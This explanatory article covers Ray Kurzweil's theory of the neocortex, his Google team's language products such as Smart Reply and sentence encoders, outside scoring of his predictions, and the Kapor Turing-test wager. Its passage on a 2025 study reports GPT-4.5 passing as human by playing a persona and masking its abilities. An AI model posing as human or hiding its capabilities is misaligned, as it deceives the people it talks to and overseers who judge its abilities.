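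McGinn's other objection is harder to answer. He said that pattern recognition is a matter of perception and has nothing to do with pain, moods, itches or the will. Kurzweil can partly reply that his modules also carry out patterns, as when someone signs their name, and that recalling a memory uses the same modules as the original experience. He assigns basic drives to older parts of the brain and says the neocortex redirects them into activities such as writing poems. But that makes the theory at best an account of the neocortex, although the title of his book implies an account of the whole mind.

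Kurzweil did not change the theory after these reviews. He presented it again in the 2014 talk, claiming "a plethora of evidence" from brain data that doubled every year. But the critics had not complained of too little data, and Marcus had asked for predictions, which a large amount of anatomy can't replace.

### Are the modules really alike?

Christof Koch, chief scientific officer of the Allen Institute for Brain Science, wrote the harshest review by a neuroscientist. According to Scientific American's *Neuroquotes of the Month...Maybe the Year*, Koch said that Kurzweil mistook the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, for cortex, and confused dendrites, which receive a neuron's incoming signals, with axons, which carry signals away. Koch also denied that brains are made "of billions of identical LEGO blocks". Brains contain hundreds of types of nerve cell, which differ in shape, active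 genes and way of signaling, and connect according to elaborate rules.

Kurzweil could answer that modules may contain many types of cell and still be the same everywhere. Koch's point counts against him only if the mixture and wiring differ from one area to another, and to some extent they do. The main visual area has far more neurons under each square millimeter than most other areas, and its fourth layer, which receives signals from the eyes, is thick. In the motor cortex that layer is thin or missing. Shortform, a publisher of book summaries, reports that researchers now distinguish 150 to 200 areas with subtle but important structural differences. Kurzweil admitted to O'Keefe that his view "runs counter to the spirit of a lot of neuroscience".

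Good evidence also supports Kurzweil's view. In people who have been blind from early life, reading Braille activates areas that handle vision in other people, which would be surprising if those areas could do only one thing. But this flexibility has limits. A stroke that destroys the main visual area usually leaves a lasting blind region, even though plenty of healthy cortex remains to take over the work.

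The columns themselves are also in doubt. Some squirrel monkeys have clear columns for the left and right eyes, others have almost none, and researchers know of no difference in how well the animals see. Most of the cortex seems to share a general plan, with local variations that matter. That is a weaker claim than Kurzweil's 300 million copies of one recognizer, and nobody has shown that groups of 100 neurons behave as he describes.

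Even a perfectly uniform cortex wouldn't be evidence for Kurzweil's theory over Hawkins's, or the reverse, because both start from Mountcastle's uniform columns. Hawkins still holds that the neocortex runs a "very repetitive algorithm", as he said in *The Thousand Brains Theory of Intelligence* on the Lex Fridman Podcast, but he has changed his mind about what the algorithm is. *Have We Missed Half of What the Neocortex Does?*, a Center for Brains, Minds and Machines summary of a talk from his company, proposes that a single column learns complete models of objects, and that neighboring columns quickly agree on what the senses have found. On that view, a column low in the hierarchy could identify a whole apple, while in Kurzweil's theory it would detect only strokes or other fragments.

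### Comparison with deep neural networks

A deep neural network is a program with many layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds them up and passes on a result. Like Kurzweil's hierarchy, a network trained on pictures tends to develop units for edges in its early layers and for more complicated shapes later. Nobody has to list the features in advance, and much the same method works for pictures, speech and text. This is close to Kurzweil's belief in a single learning method for everything, but deep networks differ from his theory in most details.

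| | Pattern recognition theory | Deep neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Basic part | A module of about 100 neurons for one pattern | A unit that adds up weighted inputs |
| Location of a concept such as "apple" | Particular modules, in many copies | Usually many units, each of which also helps with other concepts |
| What the designer specifies | How modules work, including the importance, size and variability of each input | The arrangement of layers and a way to measure error |
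| Learning | Modules take on new patterns; in Kurzweil's planned AI, genetic algorithms also tune the settings | Many small changes to the weights, each of which reduces the error |
| Expectations | Signals from higher levels lower the thresholds below | In many networks, signals run only from input to output |

Neither Kurzweil's modules nor neural networks are realistic copies of the brain. His modules have more biological detail than a network's units, but he chose much of that detail because it suited speech recognition. In his 2012 book he preferred hidden Markov models to neural networks, which largely replaced them in speech recognition over the following decade. The success of deep learning supports his general idea that layers of learned patterns can achieve a lot, but counts against his choice of method. It provides little evidence about the cortex, since engineers kept whatever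 worked, whether or not neurons do anything similar.

Today's language models resemble the APPLE example in that they learn by predicting the next piece of a text, but they do it without a hierarchy of strokes, letters and words. Each position in the text can draw directly on any earlier position. Pan (2026), in *On Intelligence, Chapter by Chapter*, judges that Hawkins was right that the brain predicts, but almost certainly wrong about how to engineer a machine that does so. Kurzweil had the chance to try his own hierarchy on language at Google, which he joined a month after his book came out.

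## What did Kurzweil do at Google?

Larry Page recruited Kurzweil personally. They had worked together on special projects for several years and had often talked about artificial intelligence, including what Kurzweil was trying to build. According to insideHPC's *Kurzweil* (2014), which summarizes his Guardian interview, Page told him, "Do it here". Page promised him the independence he'd had in his own companies, along with Google's resources. 9to5Google's *Futurist Ray Kurzweil joins Google* (2012) reported his announcement that he would start on 17 December 2012 as a director of engineering, working on machine learning and language processing. Google has many engineering directors, so articles that call him "Google's Director of Engineering" overstate the post. His one-sentence job description was to help bring natural language understanding to Google. Natural language means the language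 people speak and write, as opposed to programming languages.

### What he promised for search

In the same interview, Kurzweil said his project was ultimately to base search on understanding what language means. He wanted computers to read everything on the web and every page of every book, then answer users' questions through intelligent dialogue. Search Engine Land's *Ray Kurzweil’s Job At Google* quotes these plans at length.

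Kurzweil compared his project with Watson, the IBM system that beat two champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. He said Watson read any single page poorly but made up for it by reading 200 million pages. He wanted Google's computers to read tens of billions, and to read them better. Watson could read that John sold his red Volvo to Mary without understanding that ownership of the car had passed to her. Kurzweil said his team would "actually encode that" and try to teach the computer what documents mean.

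Google was already moving in this direction without him. Search Engine Land noted that Google's Hummingbird search algorithm aimed to find the meaning behind the words in a query, and that a user could ask how old Barack Obama was, then ask "How tall is he?" and get the right answer. Kurzweil's promises therefore partly described where the company was going, which makes it hard to credit him with later improvements in search. His team's published work is a better record of what he contributed.

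### How Smart Reply chooses an answer

The team's best-documented product was a new version of Smart Reply, which suggests three short replies to an email and lets the user send one with a tap. Other Google researchers built the original, which Google Research introduced in November 2015 in *Computer, respond to this email*. *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach et al., 2016) reported that it helped write 10 percent of all mobile replies in Inbox, a Google email app. By May 2017 the figure was about 12 percent, according to *Efficient Smart Reply, now for Gmail* (Strope and Kurzweil, 2017), the post that announced the team's version. Google released the feature in Gmail's phone apps at the same time.

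Kurzweil's team rebuilt the program that picks candidate replies for Smart Reply. Before that program runs, a neural network estimates whether an email is likely to get a short reply, which keeps suggestions off newsletters and spam. The program then picks roughly 100 good candidates from a fixed set of common messages. A final program removes near-duplicates and makes sure the last three include a "no" if the other two are a "yes".

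The original program used a neural network that read the email one word at a time, then estimated how likely each candidate reply was, also word by word. This worked well but took a lot of computing. *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (Henderson, Al-Rfou et al., 2017) describes the replacement, and Kurzweil is the last of its nine authors. The new method turns the whole email into one vector, a list of numbers, and does the same to every possible reply. An email and a reply that suit each other should get vectors that match.

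To make the vector, the program splits the text into n-grams, which are words and short runs of neighboring words. For example, "print the document" contains the pairs "print the" and "the document". The program has a vocabulary of the few hundred thousand most frequent n-grams, and during training it learns a list of 320 numbers for each one. It adds up the lists for all the n-grams in the email to get 320 totals, and a small neural network with three layers converts these into the final vector of 500 numbers. A separate network does the same for the replies.

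The program scores a reply by taking the dot product of the two vectors, which means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. Suppose the vectors had only three numbers, and an email asking whether someone had printed a document came out as (2, 0, 1). If "Yes, all done" were (1, 0, 2), its score would be 2 + 0 + 2 = 4. If "Happy birthday!" were (0, 3, 0), its score would be 0. To turn scores into probabilities, the program raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total of the results. With only these two candidates, "Yes, all done" would get about 98 percent.

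The team trained the networks on about 300 million pairs of real emails and replies, grouped in batches. For each email, the networks had to pick the true reply from all the replies in the batch. In a batch of 50, the replies to the other 49 emails served as the wrong answers. Larger batches made the task harder but improved the results. In a test with one true reply among 100, where a random guess would be right 1 percent of the time, the model was right 48 percent of the time after training on batches of 25 and 52 percent after training on batches of 50.

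A more complex network that took an email and a reply together as input scored slightly higher, 49 percent, at the same batch size. But it had to process every pairing separately, so a batch of 50 required 2,500 runs. With separate vectors, the team needed only 50 runs for the emails, 50 for the replies and one quick multiplication. Separate vectors also save time in use, because Google can calculate every reply's vector in advance and then process only the new email.

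The team tested successive versions on users and found that speed alone did not make the suggestions good. Henderson and colleagues measured how often people clicked on a suggestion and how long the system took, both relative to the original.

| Version | Clicks, relative to the original | Response time, relative to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Score every reply with the elaborate network | Too slow to test | 500% |
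| Shortlist by dot product, then rescore with the elaborate network | 67% | 10% |
| Also favor common replies | 88% | 10% |
| Also improve the training sample and use more parts of the email | 104% | 10% |
| Drop the rescoring | 104% | 2% |
| Search compressed reply vectors | 104% | 1% |

Favoring common replies brought a big improvement because the model had learned to avoid them in training, where they turned up most often as wrong answers. When asked "Did you manage to print the document?", it ranked "I have printed it" above "Yes, I did." People clicked more often on the plainer answer, so the team added a bonus for replies that a language model rated as likely in general.

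The compression in the last row replaces each reply vector with a similar one from a short list, plus a correction assembled from short lists. The computer can then look up most of the arithmetic results instead of recalculating them for every reply. In a separate test, the method found 99.89 percent of the 30 best matches and ran more than ten times as fast as a full search.

A click rate of 104 percent means that people clicked on 104 suggestions under the new system for every 100 under the original, which is a small gain. The larger achievement is the hundredfold cut in time, which makes it much cheaper to run a feature that handles hundreds of millions of messages a day. The new system could only choose among replies that people had already written, a limitation that the original's word-by-word method did not strictly require. Henderson and colleagues acknowledged that they had not addressed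 generating new replies.

### The sentence encoders

The team then built a general tool for turning sentences into vectors. *Universal Sentence Encoder* (Cer, Yang and colleagues, 2018) presents two versions, which each convert a sentence into 512 numbers. Google made both available to other programmers for free. Kurzweil is again the last author.

The version that needs less computing, a deep averaging network, averages the vectors of the words and word pairs in a sentence and passes the result through a neural network. The more accurate version uses the transformer, a design in which the representation of each word draws directly on all the other words. The computing needed for this step grows with the square of the sentence's length, so a sentence four times as long needs about sixteen times as much. The computing needed for the averaging network grows only in proportion to length.

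The encoder compares two sentences by the angle between their vectors. The similarity is 1 if the angle is zero and 0.5 if the vectors are at right angles. On a standard test, the correlation between these scores and human judgments of similarity was 0.78 for the transformer version and 0.72 for the averaging version, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

The encoder's main benefit was that programmers needed far fewer labeled examples for a new task. In one task, deciding whether phrases from movie reviews were positive or negative, a program that used the transformer encoder was right 84.9 percent of the time after training on 1,000 examples. A good program trained from scratch needed all 67,349 examples to do equally well.

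Cer and colleagues also tested the encoder for biases it might have learned from its training text. GloVe, an older set of word vectors, associated male names with careers and female names with family, with a very large gap of 1.81 standard deviations. The averaging encoder's gap was only 0.02. On another test, however, it associated mental illness with being temporary and physical illness with being permanent slightly more strongly than GloVe did. The team recommended that users check for bias independently.

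*Multilingual Universal Sentence Encoder for Semantic Retrieval* (Yang, Cer et al., 2019) extended the method to 16 languages, counting simplified and traditional Chinese separately. Yang and colleagues trained one encoder on translated pairs, so that a sentence and its translation get similar vectors. They then tested how often it could find the translation of an English sentence from United Nations documents among 11.3 million candidates. The transformer version ranked the right sentence first 83 percent of the time in French and 79 percent in Chinese, compared with 86 and 88 percent for the best existing system. Yang and colleagues blamed the gap in Chinese on using one vocabulary for all 16 languages, which tended to break Chinese text into single characters.

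Another of their tests bears directly on Kurzweil's promise to base search on meaning. It compared how well the encoder and BM25, a standard formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query, could find the paragraph that answered a question. On a set of about 2,000 paragraphs, the encoder ranked the right one first 63.5 percent of the time and BM25 61.6 percent. Word matching probably had an advantage, since the question writers had been looking at the paragraphs and would have reused some of the words. Still, searching by meaning, as well as machines could do it in 2019, improved on word matching by only about two points in this test.

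Researchers outside Google found the encoders useful. For example, *If I Hear You Correctly* (2020), a study of chatbots that conduct interviews, reports that BERT-Large, a language model from another Google team, had comparable accuracy but took up twice as much storage per sentence. Sentence Transformers, a popular open-source library for making sentence vectors, includes a version of the Smart Reply training method and cites the paper.

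### Talk to Books

In April 2018, the team released Talk to Books, the public demonstration that came closest to what Kurzweil had promised in 2014. The user typed a question or statement, and Talk to Books searched every sentence in more than 100,000 books for good responses, without relying on shared keywords. Kurzweil and Bernstein (2018) wrote in *Introducing Semantic Experiences with Talk to Books and Semantris* that the team had trained the models on a billion pairs of sentences that resembled conversation. Semantris, a word game released alongside it, used the same technology to rank words by how well they fitted the player's hint.

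Kurzweil and Bernstein acknowledged the limits of Talk to Books. It evaluated each sentence by itself, so it could return one that looked good but meant something else in context, and the reason for a match was not always obvious. It also gave famous books no advantage over obscure ones, which the pair presented partly as a benefit because it might help readers discover unexpected authors.

Talk to Books was small compared with the 2014 plan. It covered well under 1 percent of the tens of millions of books Google had scanned, and it returned passages for the user to read rather than composing answers or carrying on a dialogue. Google later brought language models into its main search engine. It began using BERT there in 2019 and putting AI-written answers above many lists of results in 2024. That is close to what Kurzweil had described, but it came from larger efforts by other groups.

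His team also approached understanding differently from his red Volvo example in the interview, where he spoke of encoding facts such as a change of ownership. Henderson and colleagues argued against systems that rely on people writing such representations by hand, which they considered brittle. They had the networks learn their own representations and wrote that a system "shows evidence of understanding when it offers useful responses". By that standard, Smart Reply understood something about email, but a system can learn that "Congratulations!" suits a message about a car sale without working out who now owns the car.

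### Did his theory of mind guide the work?

Kurzweil and his colleagues said that their work at Google drew on his theory of the neocortex. Henderson and colleagues cite *How to Create a Mind*, summarize its theory, and write that they "adopt such a hierarchical structure". Strope and Kurzweil gave Gmail users a similar explanation, describing "hierarchies of modules, each of which can learn, remember, and recognize a sequential pattern". The Talk to Books announcement repeats the idea.

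The theory did influence at least one decision. Networks that read word by word can connect words that are far apart, but they are slow. Henderson and colleagues reasoned that they could use a faster method, adding up n-grams, because the hierarchy would connect distant words. In a preliminary experiment, they tested how much word order this method lost by having another network rebuild a sentence from the sum alone. Its perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word, was about 1.2, where 1 means no uncertainty. Most of the word order had survived, so the faster method was reasonable.

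The hierarchy in the finished system has only two layers, however, according to Strope and Kurzweil. The lower one judges possible replies from a single part of the email, such as the subject line or the body, and the upper one combines those judgments. The hierarchy in Kurzweil's book runs from pen strokes up to irony. Smart Reply has no modules for particular words or ideas, and no signals travel down through it. It learns as other deep neural networks do, not with the hidden Markov models and genetic algorithms he had recommended.

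The results also don't show that the hierarchy helped users. The click rate rose from 88 to 104 percent of the original's when the team added the two-layer structure and a better training sample in the same step. A fair test would have added them one at a time. The compression method is also called hierarchical, but that refers to how it stores vectors and is unrelated to the brain.

The connection is even weaker for the Universal Sentence Encoder. Cer and colleagues explain their designs as a tradeoff between accuracy and computing resources, and don't mention the neocortex. They took the transformer and the averaging network from other researchers' earlier papers. The transformer also conflicts with the reasoning behind Smart Reply, because it connects distant words directly instead of through a hierarchy, and it was more accurate than the averaging network on most tests. Its stack of layers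 could be called a hierarchy of increasingly abstract ideas, but so could the layers of nearly any deep neural network.

The theory therefore seems to have served as inspiration and as a way to explain the products to the public. An engineer who had never read the book could have built the same systems from the other papers the team cites.

### His part in Google's large models

Ashish Vaswani and seven co-authors introduced the transformer in a 2017 paper. Kurzweil was not one of them, but his team soon used the transformer in encoders designed to compare sentences rather than write them. The models that led to today's chatbots write text one piece at a time, as the original Smart Reply could in principle have done. The team's approach was right for an email feature that needed to use little computing power, and comparing vectors is still a common way to find documents for chatbots to use,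 but it did not lead to the main advance in language AI.

It is also unclear how much of the team's work was Kurzweil's own. The head of a group is often listed last among a paper's authors, and other people led some of the main technical work. Kurzweil and Bernstein credit Brian Strope and Yun-Hsuan Sung with leading the core search technology, and Sanjiv Kumar and two colleagues with the fast matching. Several of the papers, including *Learning Semantic Textual Similarity from Conversations* (2018), thank "teammates from Descartes", apparently the group's name inside Google. Kurzweil co-wrote that paper, which describes an encoder that learned from exchanges on Reddit.

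Kurzweil is formally connected to LaMDA, a large language model that Google built for conversation. The bibliography of *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022) lists him near the end of the *LaMDA* (2022) paper's almost 60 authors. The list also includes Rachel Bernstein, Aaron Cohen and Igor Krivokon, who had worked on Talk to Books. This suggests that members of his group contributed to LaMDA, though such a long list doesn't show what each person did.

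There is less evidence about Kurzweil's work on PaLM 2, the large language model that Google released in 2023. LLMpeople, an independent online directory of AI researchers, links him to the model's technical report and lists him under Google Gemini, the name of the company's later models, but does not describe his role or contribution. This doesn't show that he helped develop PaLM 2, because reports on large models can also name people who advised the project or supported it in other ways.

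### His title and present status

In April 2018, Kurzweil was still signing Google's announcements as a director of engineering. By 2024 his title was "Principal Researcher and AI Visionary", according to the speaker biography published by MIT Technology Review. The new title emphasizes research and ideas over managing engineers, but it doesn't describe his daily work.

LLMpeople gives the same title in an entry last reviewed on 29 March 2026, and names Kurzweil's own website as its official source. This is good evidence that he was still at Google in spring 2026, more than thirteen years after Page hired him, but it doesn't come from Google or show whether he still held the post that October.

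## How accurate have Kurzweil's predictions been?

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil described 2009 as if he were already living in it, so readers could check his predictions once the year was over. Kurzweil (2010) checked them himself in *How My Predictions Are Faring*. Of his 147 predictions for 2009, he judged 115 "entirely correct", 12 "essentially correct", 17 "partially correct" and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 86 percent of the total, a figure his admirers still quote. Luu gives Peter Diamandis as an example in *Futurist predictions*, a comparison of futurists' records.

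### How he scored himself

Kurzweil calls a prediction "essentially correct" if it had not come true by the end of 2009 but seemed likely to within a year or two. His supercomputer prediction is the best argument for this category. He had written that by 2009 the fastest machines would perform 20 quadrillion calculations per second, his estimate at the time for the human brain. IBM's Roadrunner reached a little more than one quadrillion, so the prediction was almost twenty times too high. But IBM was already building Sequoia, a machine of roughly the predicted speed, and had it running in 2012, so the prediction was three years late, a modest error for a forecast of a steep trend.

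Other verdicts of "essentially correct" are harder to defend. Kurzweil predicted that many flying weapons would be "the size of small birds, or smaller". His main example of one in service is the Raven-B, which has a wingspan of four and a half feet and carries cameras. The bird-sized aircraft he lists were still in development. He also predicted more than a hundred computers in the average household. The market research he cites puts the average at about 30, and he adds three dozen for the car, for a total of about 66.

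Kurzweil's rating of a prediction as simply "correct" often depends on reading a word very loosely. He predicted that phone calls would "routinely" include high-resolution moving images and marked this correct, while acknowledging that most American wireless carriers did not yet offer video calls. He also marked correct his prediction that at least half of all transactions would take place online. His reason was that banks and currency traders did business that way, though most readers would have taken "transactions" to mean shopping.

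He also marked as correct his prediction of "continuous economic expansion and prosperity" in the ten years to 2009, "despite occasional corrections". Those years ended in the worst recession since the 1930s, though "occasional corrections" is vague enough to cover almost any recession. According to Kurzweil's own table, output per person in the United States, adjusted for inflation, grew from $38,592 in 1999 to $42,247 in 2009, or less than 1 percent a year. Output per person fell in both 2008 and 2009.

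Kurzweil gave himself partial credit for his prediction that people would create most text by dictating it. His evidence was that a dictation app had become popular on the iPhone in December 2009. He concedes that people did not dictate most text, although the prediction was mainly that they would.

Kurzweil marked as wrong his prediction of a trillion-dollar company, by which he meant Microsoft. Microsoft reached that value in 2019. He also marked as wrong his prediction of intelligent highways, where a car would lock onto sensors in the road and drive itself. He thought these were "about ten years off", which was again too early. The cars that now drive themselves in some cities rely mainly on their own sensors and maps.

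Several of the correct predictions describe Kurzweil's own products. He forecast palm-sized devices that read print to blind people, read electronic documents aloud, help with navigation and respond to voice commands. He counted these as four separate predictions and cited his company's K-NFB Reader Mobile for each. He could help make them come true, as with his 2001 forecast of a handheld reader.

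The total of 147 is also a matter of judgment. In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven predictions for 2009 that seemed wrong. Kurzweil replied that the book contained 108 predictions, of which 89 were entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, a combined 94.4 percent. By October he had found 39 more, and his score had dropped to 86 percent, largely because the number he rated partially correct had grown from 3 to 17. He deserves credit for publishing the lower figure with a verdict and a reason for every item, which few forecasters do, but the eight-point drop between his own two counts shows that the score is not very precise.

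### What outside scorers found

John Rennie, a former editor in chief of *Scientific American*, thought Kurzweil's predictions were too loosely worded to score as a percentage. In *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, published in IEEE Spectrum in late 2010, he argues that the clearest successes were often unoriginal and that most of the rest had so many loopholes that almost nothing could prove them wrong.

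Rennie's first example is from a 2005 talk in which Kurzweil said that computers would disappear by 2010 because they would be small enough to fit into people's clothing and surroundings. Rennie points out that people could already buy smartphones and tablets in 2005, if that was what Kurzweil meant, and that anything more had not happened.

Rennie also examined Kurzweil's most celebrated success, his 1990 forecast that portable computers would connect people to international networks of libraries and information services. Only about 2 million people had internet access that year, and 124 million had it by 2000. But many other people were right about this too. In 1987 the French were already using almost three million Minitel terminals to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers, and about 40 online services in the United States had a total of 750,000 customers. Kurzweil's forecast in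 the same 1990 book that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998 is a better example of his skill, because it specified a clear event and date. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

Kurzweil predicted that three-dimensional chips would be in common use by 2009 and insisted that they were. Rennie checked this claim against the market. A 2008 survey projected that even by 2015 these chips would make up only about a quarter of the memory market and 6 percent of the rest. In his own report, Kurzweil repeats a 6 percent projection for 2015 while defending his verdict of "correct".

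In March 2012 the *Forbes* writer Alex Knapp checked twelve of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and found one correct, four partly correct and seven wrong. One of the twelve, quoted in The New Atlantis, was that prices would fall outside the computer industry as well as inside it. The table in Kurzweil's report shows the general price level in the United States rising by about 27 percent between 1999 and 2009. Kurzweil would answer that official statistics miss most improvements in quality, but he had predicted a fall in prices.

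Kurzweil replied on the *Forbes* site the next day, and 33rd Square's *Ray Kurzweil Defends His Predictions* (2012) reprints the opening of his reply. Knapp's headline had called the predictions "mostly inaccurate". Kurzweil called the headline "blatantly inaccurate", since he had made 147 predictions. He had already accused earlier critics of selection bias, that is, of picking out the failures and ignoring the rest.

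That is a fair complaint about any small sample, but it can't explain the whole difference. If Kurzweil graded himself correctly, only three predictions in the book were wrong, so even a critic looking for failures could not have found seven. Knapp must have judged several of the same statements differently.

The largest outside assessments are by Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who organized volunteers through the blog LessWrong. In a summary quoted in Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, Armstrong wrote that his first assessment, of the predictions for 2009, found them about evenly split between right and wrong. He considered this pretty good for predictions made ten years ahead. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) also uses Kurzweil's 1999 book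 as one of its five case studies.

For the second assessment, in 2020, Armstrong divided what the book says about 2019 into 105 statements. Of 46 volunteers, 34 returned their marks, and 24 of those marked every statement. The 34 made 3,078 judgments on a scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle.

| Scorer | Year predicted | Statements | Right | In between | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
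| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94%, including 12% expected soon | 3% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86%, including 8% expected soon | 12% | 2% |
| Knapp, 2012 | 2009 | 12 | 8% | 33% | 58% |
| Armstrong's volunteers, 2020 | 2019 | 105 | 24%, including 12% "weakly true" | 10% | 67%, including 15% "weakly false" |

Some totals don't come to exactly 100 percent because of rounding. Much of the large drop in accuracy between 2009 and 2019 comes from predictions about virtual reality. Kurzweil expected phone calls in 2019 to include three-dimensional images so good that a person could not tell whether someone was physically in the room. He also expected artificial touch to be widely available and "fully convincing", but neither technology existed in 2019.

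Many of the statements were about the same few technologies, so the 105 marks are not independent tests of his judgment. One mistake about virtual reality counted against him repeatedly, and being right about portable computers had earned him several points for 2009.

A reader who had graded the earlier predictions thought Kurzweil overestimated how much hardware and biology would change but did much better on software, according to his comment on *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong's post about the 2009 results. His example is machine translation in ordinary conversation, which had become practical only in the few years before 2019 and which few people in 1999 would have predicted from the methods of the time. If he is right, the score for 2019 may understate how well Kurzweil foresaw AI.

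### Why the scores are so far apart

A prediction in the book often contains several claims. For example, Kurzweil wrote in one sentence that personal computers would come in many sizes and shapes and that people would commonly have them embedded in wristwatches, rings and earrings. The first claim was true in 2009, but the second was true only if an iPod clipped to a sleeve counted as jewelry, as Kurzweil argued it did.

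Scorers have to decide whether to mark a prediction with several claims as a whole or claim by claim. If a prediction makes four independent claims, each with an 80 percent chance of being right, marking them separately gives an average score of about 80 percent, while requiring all four to be right gives about 41 percent. One reader of Armstrong's assessments who required every part of a prediction to be basically right reported scores of 10 to 20 percent, where Armstrong's were above 50.

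Marking each part of a prediction separately is a good way to find out how much Kurzweil knew about where technology was going, but marking the prediction as a whole is better for someone who wanted to rely on it. For example, a business selling computerized earrings would have failed even though laptops got thinner.

Vague words cause a second kind of disagreement. Kurzweil defended his prediction about displays built into eyeglasses by pointing out that he had said only that people would use them, not that they would be common. On that reading, a few military units and a few buyers in Japan were enough to make the prediction true. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* wrote that charitable readers mark a vague prediction as basically true and less charitable ones don't. The commenter added that vagueness can also hurt Kurzweil, because scorers who misunderstand a prediction replace it with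 a more or less random one, and most random predictions are false.

Rennie noticed that Kurzweil changes how literally he reads his predictions to suit the case. Kurzweil objects when critics interpret his words too literally, but defends his eyeglasses prediction by insisting on exactly what he wrote.

The third disagreement is over lateness. Kurzweil argues that he made his predictions by decade, so a year or two hardly matters, and that his critics had expected delays of decades or centuries. This is a good answer to people who said something would never happen, but a weaker defense of his dates, because delays usually grow with the length of the forecast. A prediction made in 1999 for 2009 that came true in 2011 took about 20 percent longer than he had forecast. The same proportional delay would move his 2029 forecast to 2035.

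Kurzweil made forecasts to time his inventions, but Rennie points out that anyone who had planned a business around his predictions of self-driving highways or widespread speech translation would have been in trouble.

On his blog, Hinesight, the futurist Andy Hines calls Kurzweil's scoring of his own predictions "essentially sound" apart from a few quibbles. Hines had recently reviewed his own forecasts from the 1990s and found 66 percent correct and 22 percent essentially correct, a total of 88 percent. The similarity between their results could mean that Kurzweil was no more generous to himself than other futurists are, or equally that forecasters who grade their own work tend to arrive at a figure in the high eighties.

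Even an agreed percentage would mean little without a measure of how difficult the predictions were. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan a perfect score and attributes it to Caplan's very conservative predictions and habit of betting against other people's bad ones. Kurzweil's 147 predictions include forecasts that the United States would still have the leading economy and that China would be a powerful one. A correct forecast of either counts as much as one of speech translation on a phone. Scorers could correct for this by asking what an ordinary informed person would have predicted in 1999 and crediting Kurzweil only for doing better, but none of these scorers did.

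### The wager with Mitch Kapor

The deadline for Kurzweil's most important prediction has not yet arrived. In 2002 he bet Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The two men put up $20,000, which will go with interest to a charity the winner chooses. It is the first wager on Long Bets, a website the Long Now Foundation set up for long-term predictions.

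Kapor argued that human intelligence depends on having a body, emotions and a lifetime of experience. He could imagine a machine getting a perfect score on a college entrance exam, but he thought a long conversation would expose what it lacked.

They agreed on much stricter rules than most Turing tests have. Three judges each interview four candidates by text, a computer and three people, for two hours per candidate. The computer then has to meet two conditions:

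- At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
- When the judges rank the four candidates from least to most human, the computer's median rank equals or beats that of at least two of the three people.

The second condition matters because a lenient judge might call all four candidates human. Ranking them forces a comparison.

Researchers have since shown that language models can pass a shorter test. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had judges hold two five-minute text conversations at once, one with a person and one with a machine, and then choose which was the person. The judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73 percent of the time, when 50 percent would mean that they could not tell the difference. They chose ELIZA, a simple chat program from the 1960s, 23 percent of the time.

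GPT-4.5 did this well only when the researchers told it to play a shy young person who knew internet slang. Without those instructions it got 36 percent. A machine that answers too quickly or knows too much reveals that it is a machine, so the test partly measures how well a machine can hide its abilities.

In 1950 Turing wrote about judges who question a machine for five minutes, so someone could reasonably claim that machines passed his test four years ahead of Kurzweil's date. The wager requires two-hour conversations, however, so passing a five-minute test is not enough to win it. In two hours, a judge can return to earlier answers, teach the candidate something new or look for contradictions in its life story. The models have improved a great deal since GPT-4.5, and Kurzweil now looks much more likely to win than he did in 2002.

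Kurzweil has already prepared for a near miss. In a film based on *The Singularity Is Near*, his fictional AI, Ramona, fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes in 2033. He accepts that Kapor would then win their bet, but says his own vision would still be "essentially correct". He is right if the alternative is that passing the test takes centuries. But his prediction of 2029 is more precise than "this century", and people quote him for the date.

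### How unusual was 2029?

Kurzweil often tells interviewers that Stanford responded to his forecast by holding a conference of AI experts, and that most of them thought it would take about a century. The event that seems to fit best is a symposium at Stanford on 1 April 2000. Its organizer, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, asked a panel of eight a question that already specified a century: "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?"

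Other speakers on that panel also expected intelligent machines much sooner. Bill Joy had just called them possible by 2030 in a *Wired* essay, and the roboticist Hans Moravec had forecast human-level machines by about 2040. A panel and its audience are also not a representative sample of the field. Still, Kurzweil's general point that many experts dismissed the date is well supported. As late as 2010, Rennie reported that neuroscientists and AI researchers considered it highly unrealistic.

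By 2026 Kurzweil's 2029 forecast was no longer extreme, although forecasters mean different things by AGI. The two Metaculus dates, August 2028 and October 2032, are for different achievements. The earlier date requires a single system to pass a Turing test, do well on a school mathematics exam, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, and learn an old video game. The later one requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test with judges trying to expose it, and to control a robot that assembles a model car. Kurzweil's date falls between them, and his wager requires a long Turing test but not the robot task.

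The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, defines AGI much more strictly, as AI that does better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly not physical. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), it reports median dates of 2050 from the experts and 2047 from the best forecasters. Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median panelist considered 80 percent likely, so allowing for the other 20 percent would push them later. However, the institute also says that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

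The AI Futures Project, a research group known for short timelines, distinguishes an automated coder that could replace all the programmers on an AI project from a later milestone, a system as good as the top experts at virtually every mental task. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimate that the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every 4 to 4.5 months.

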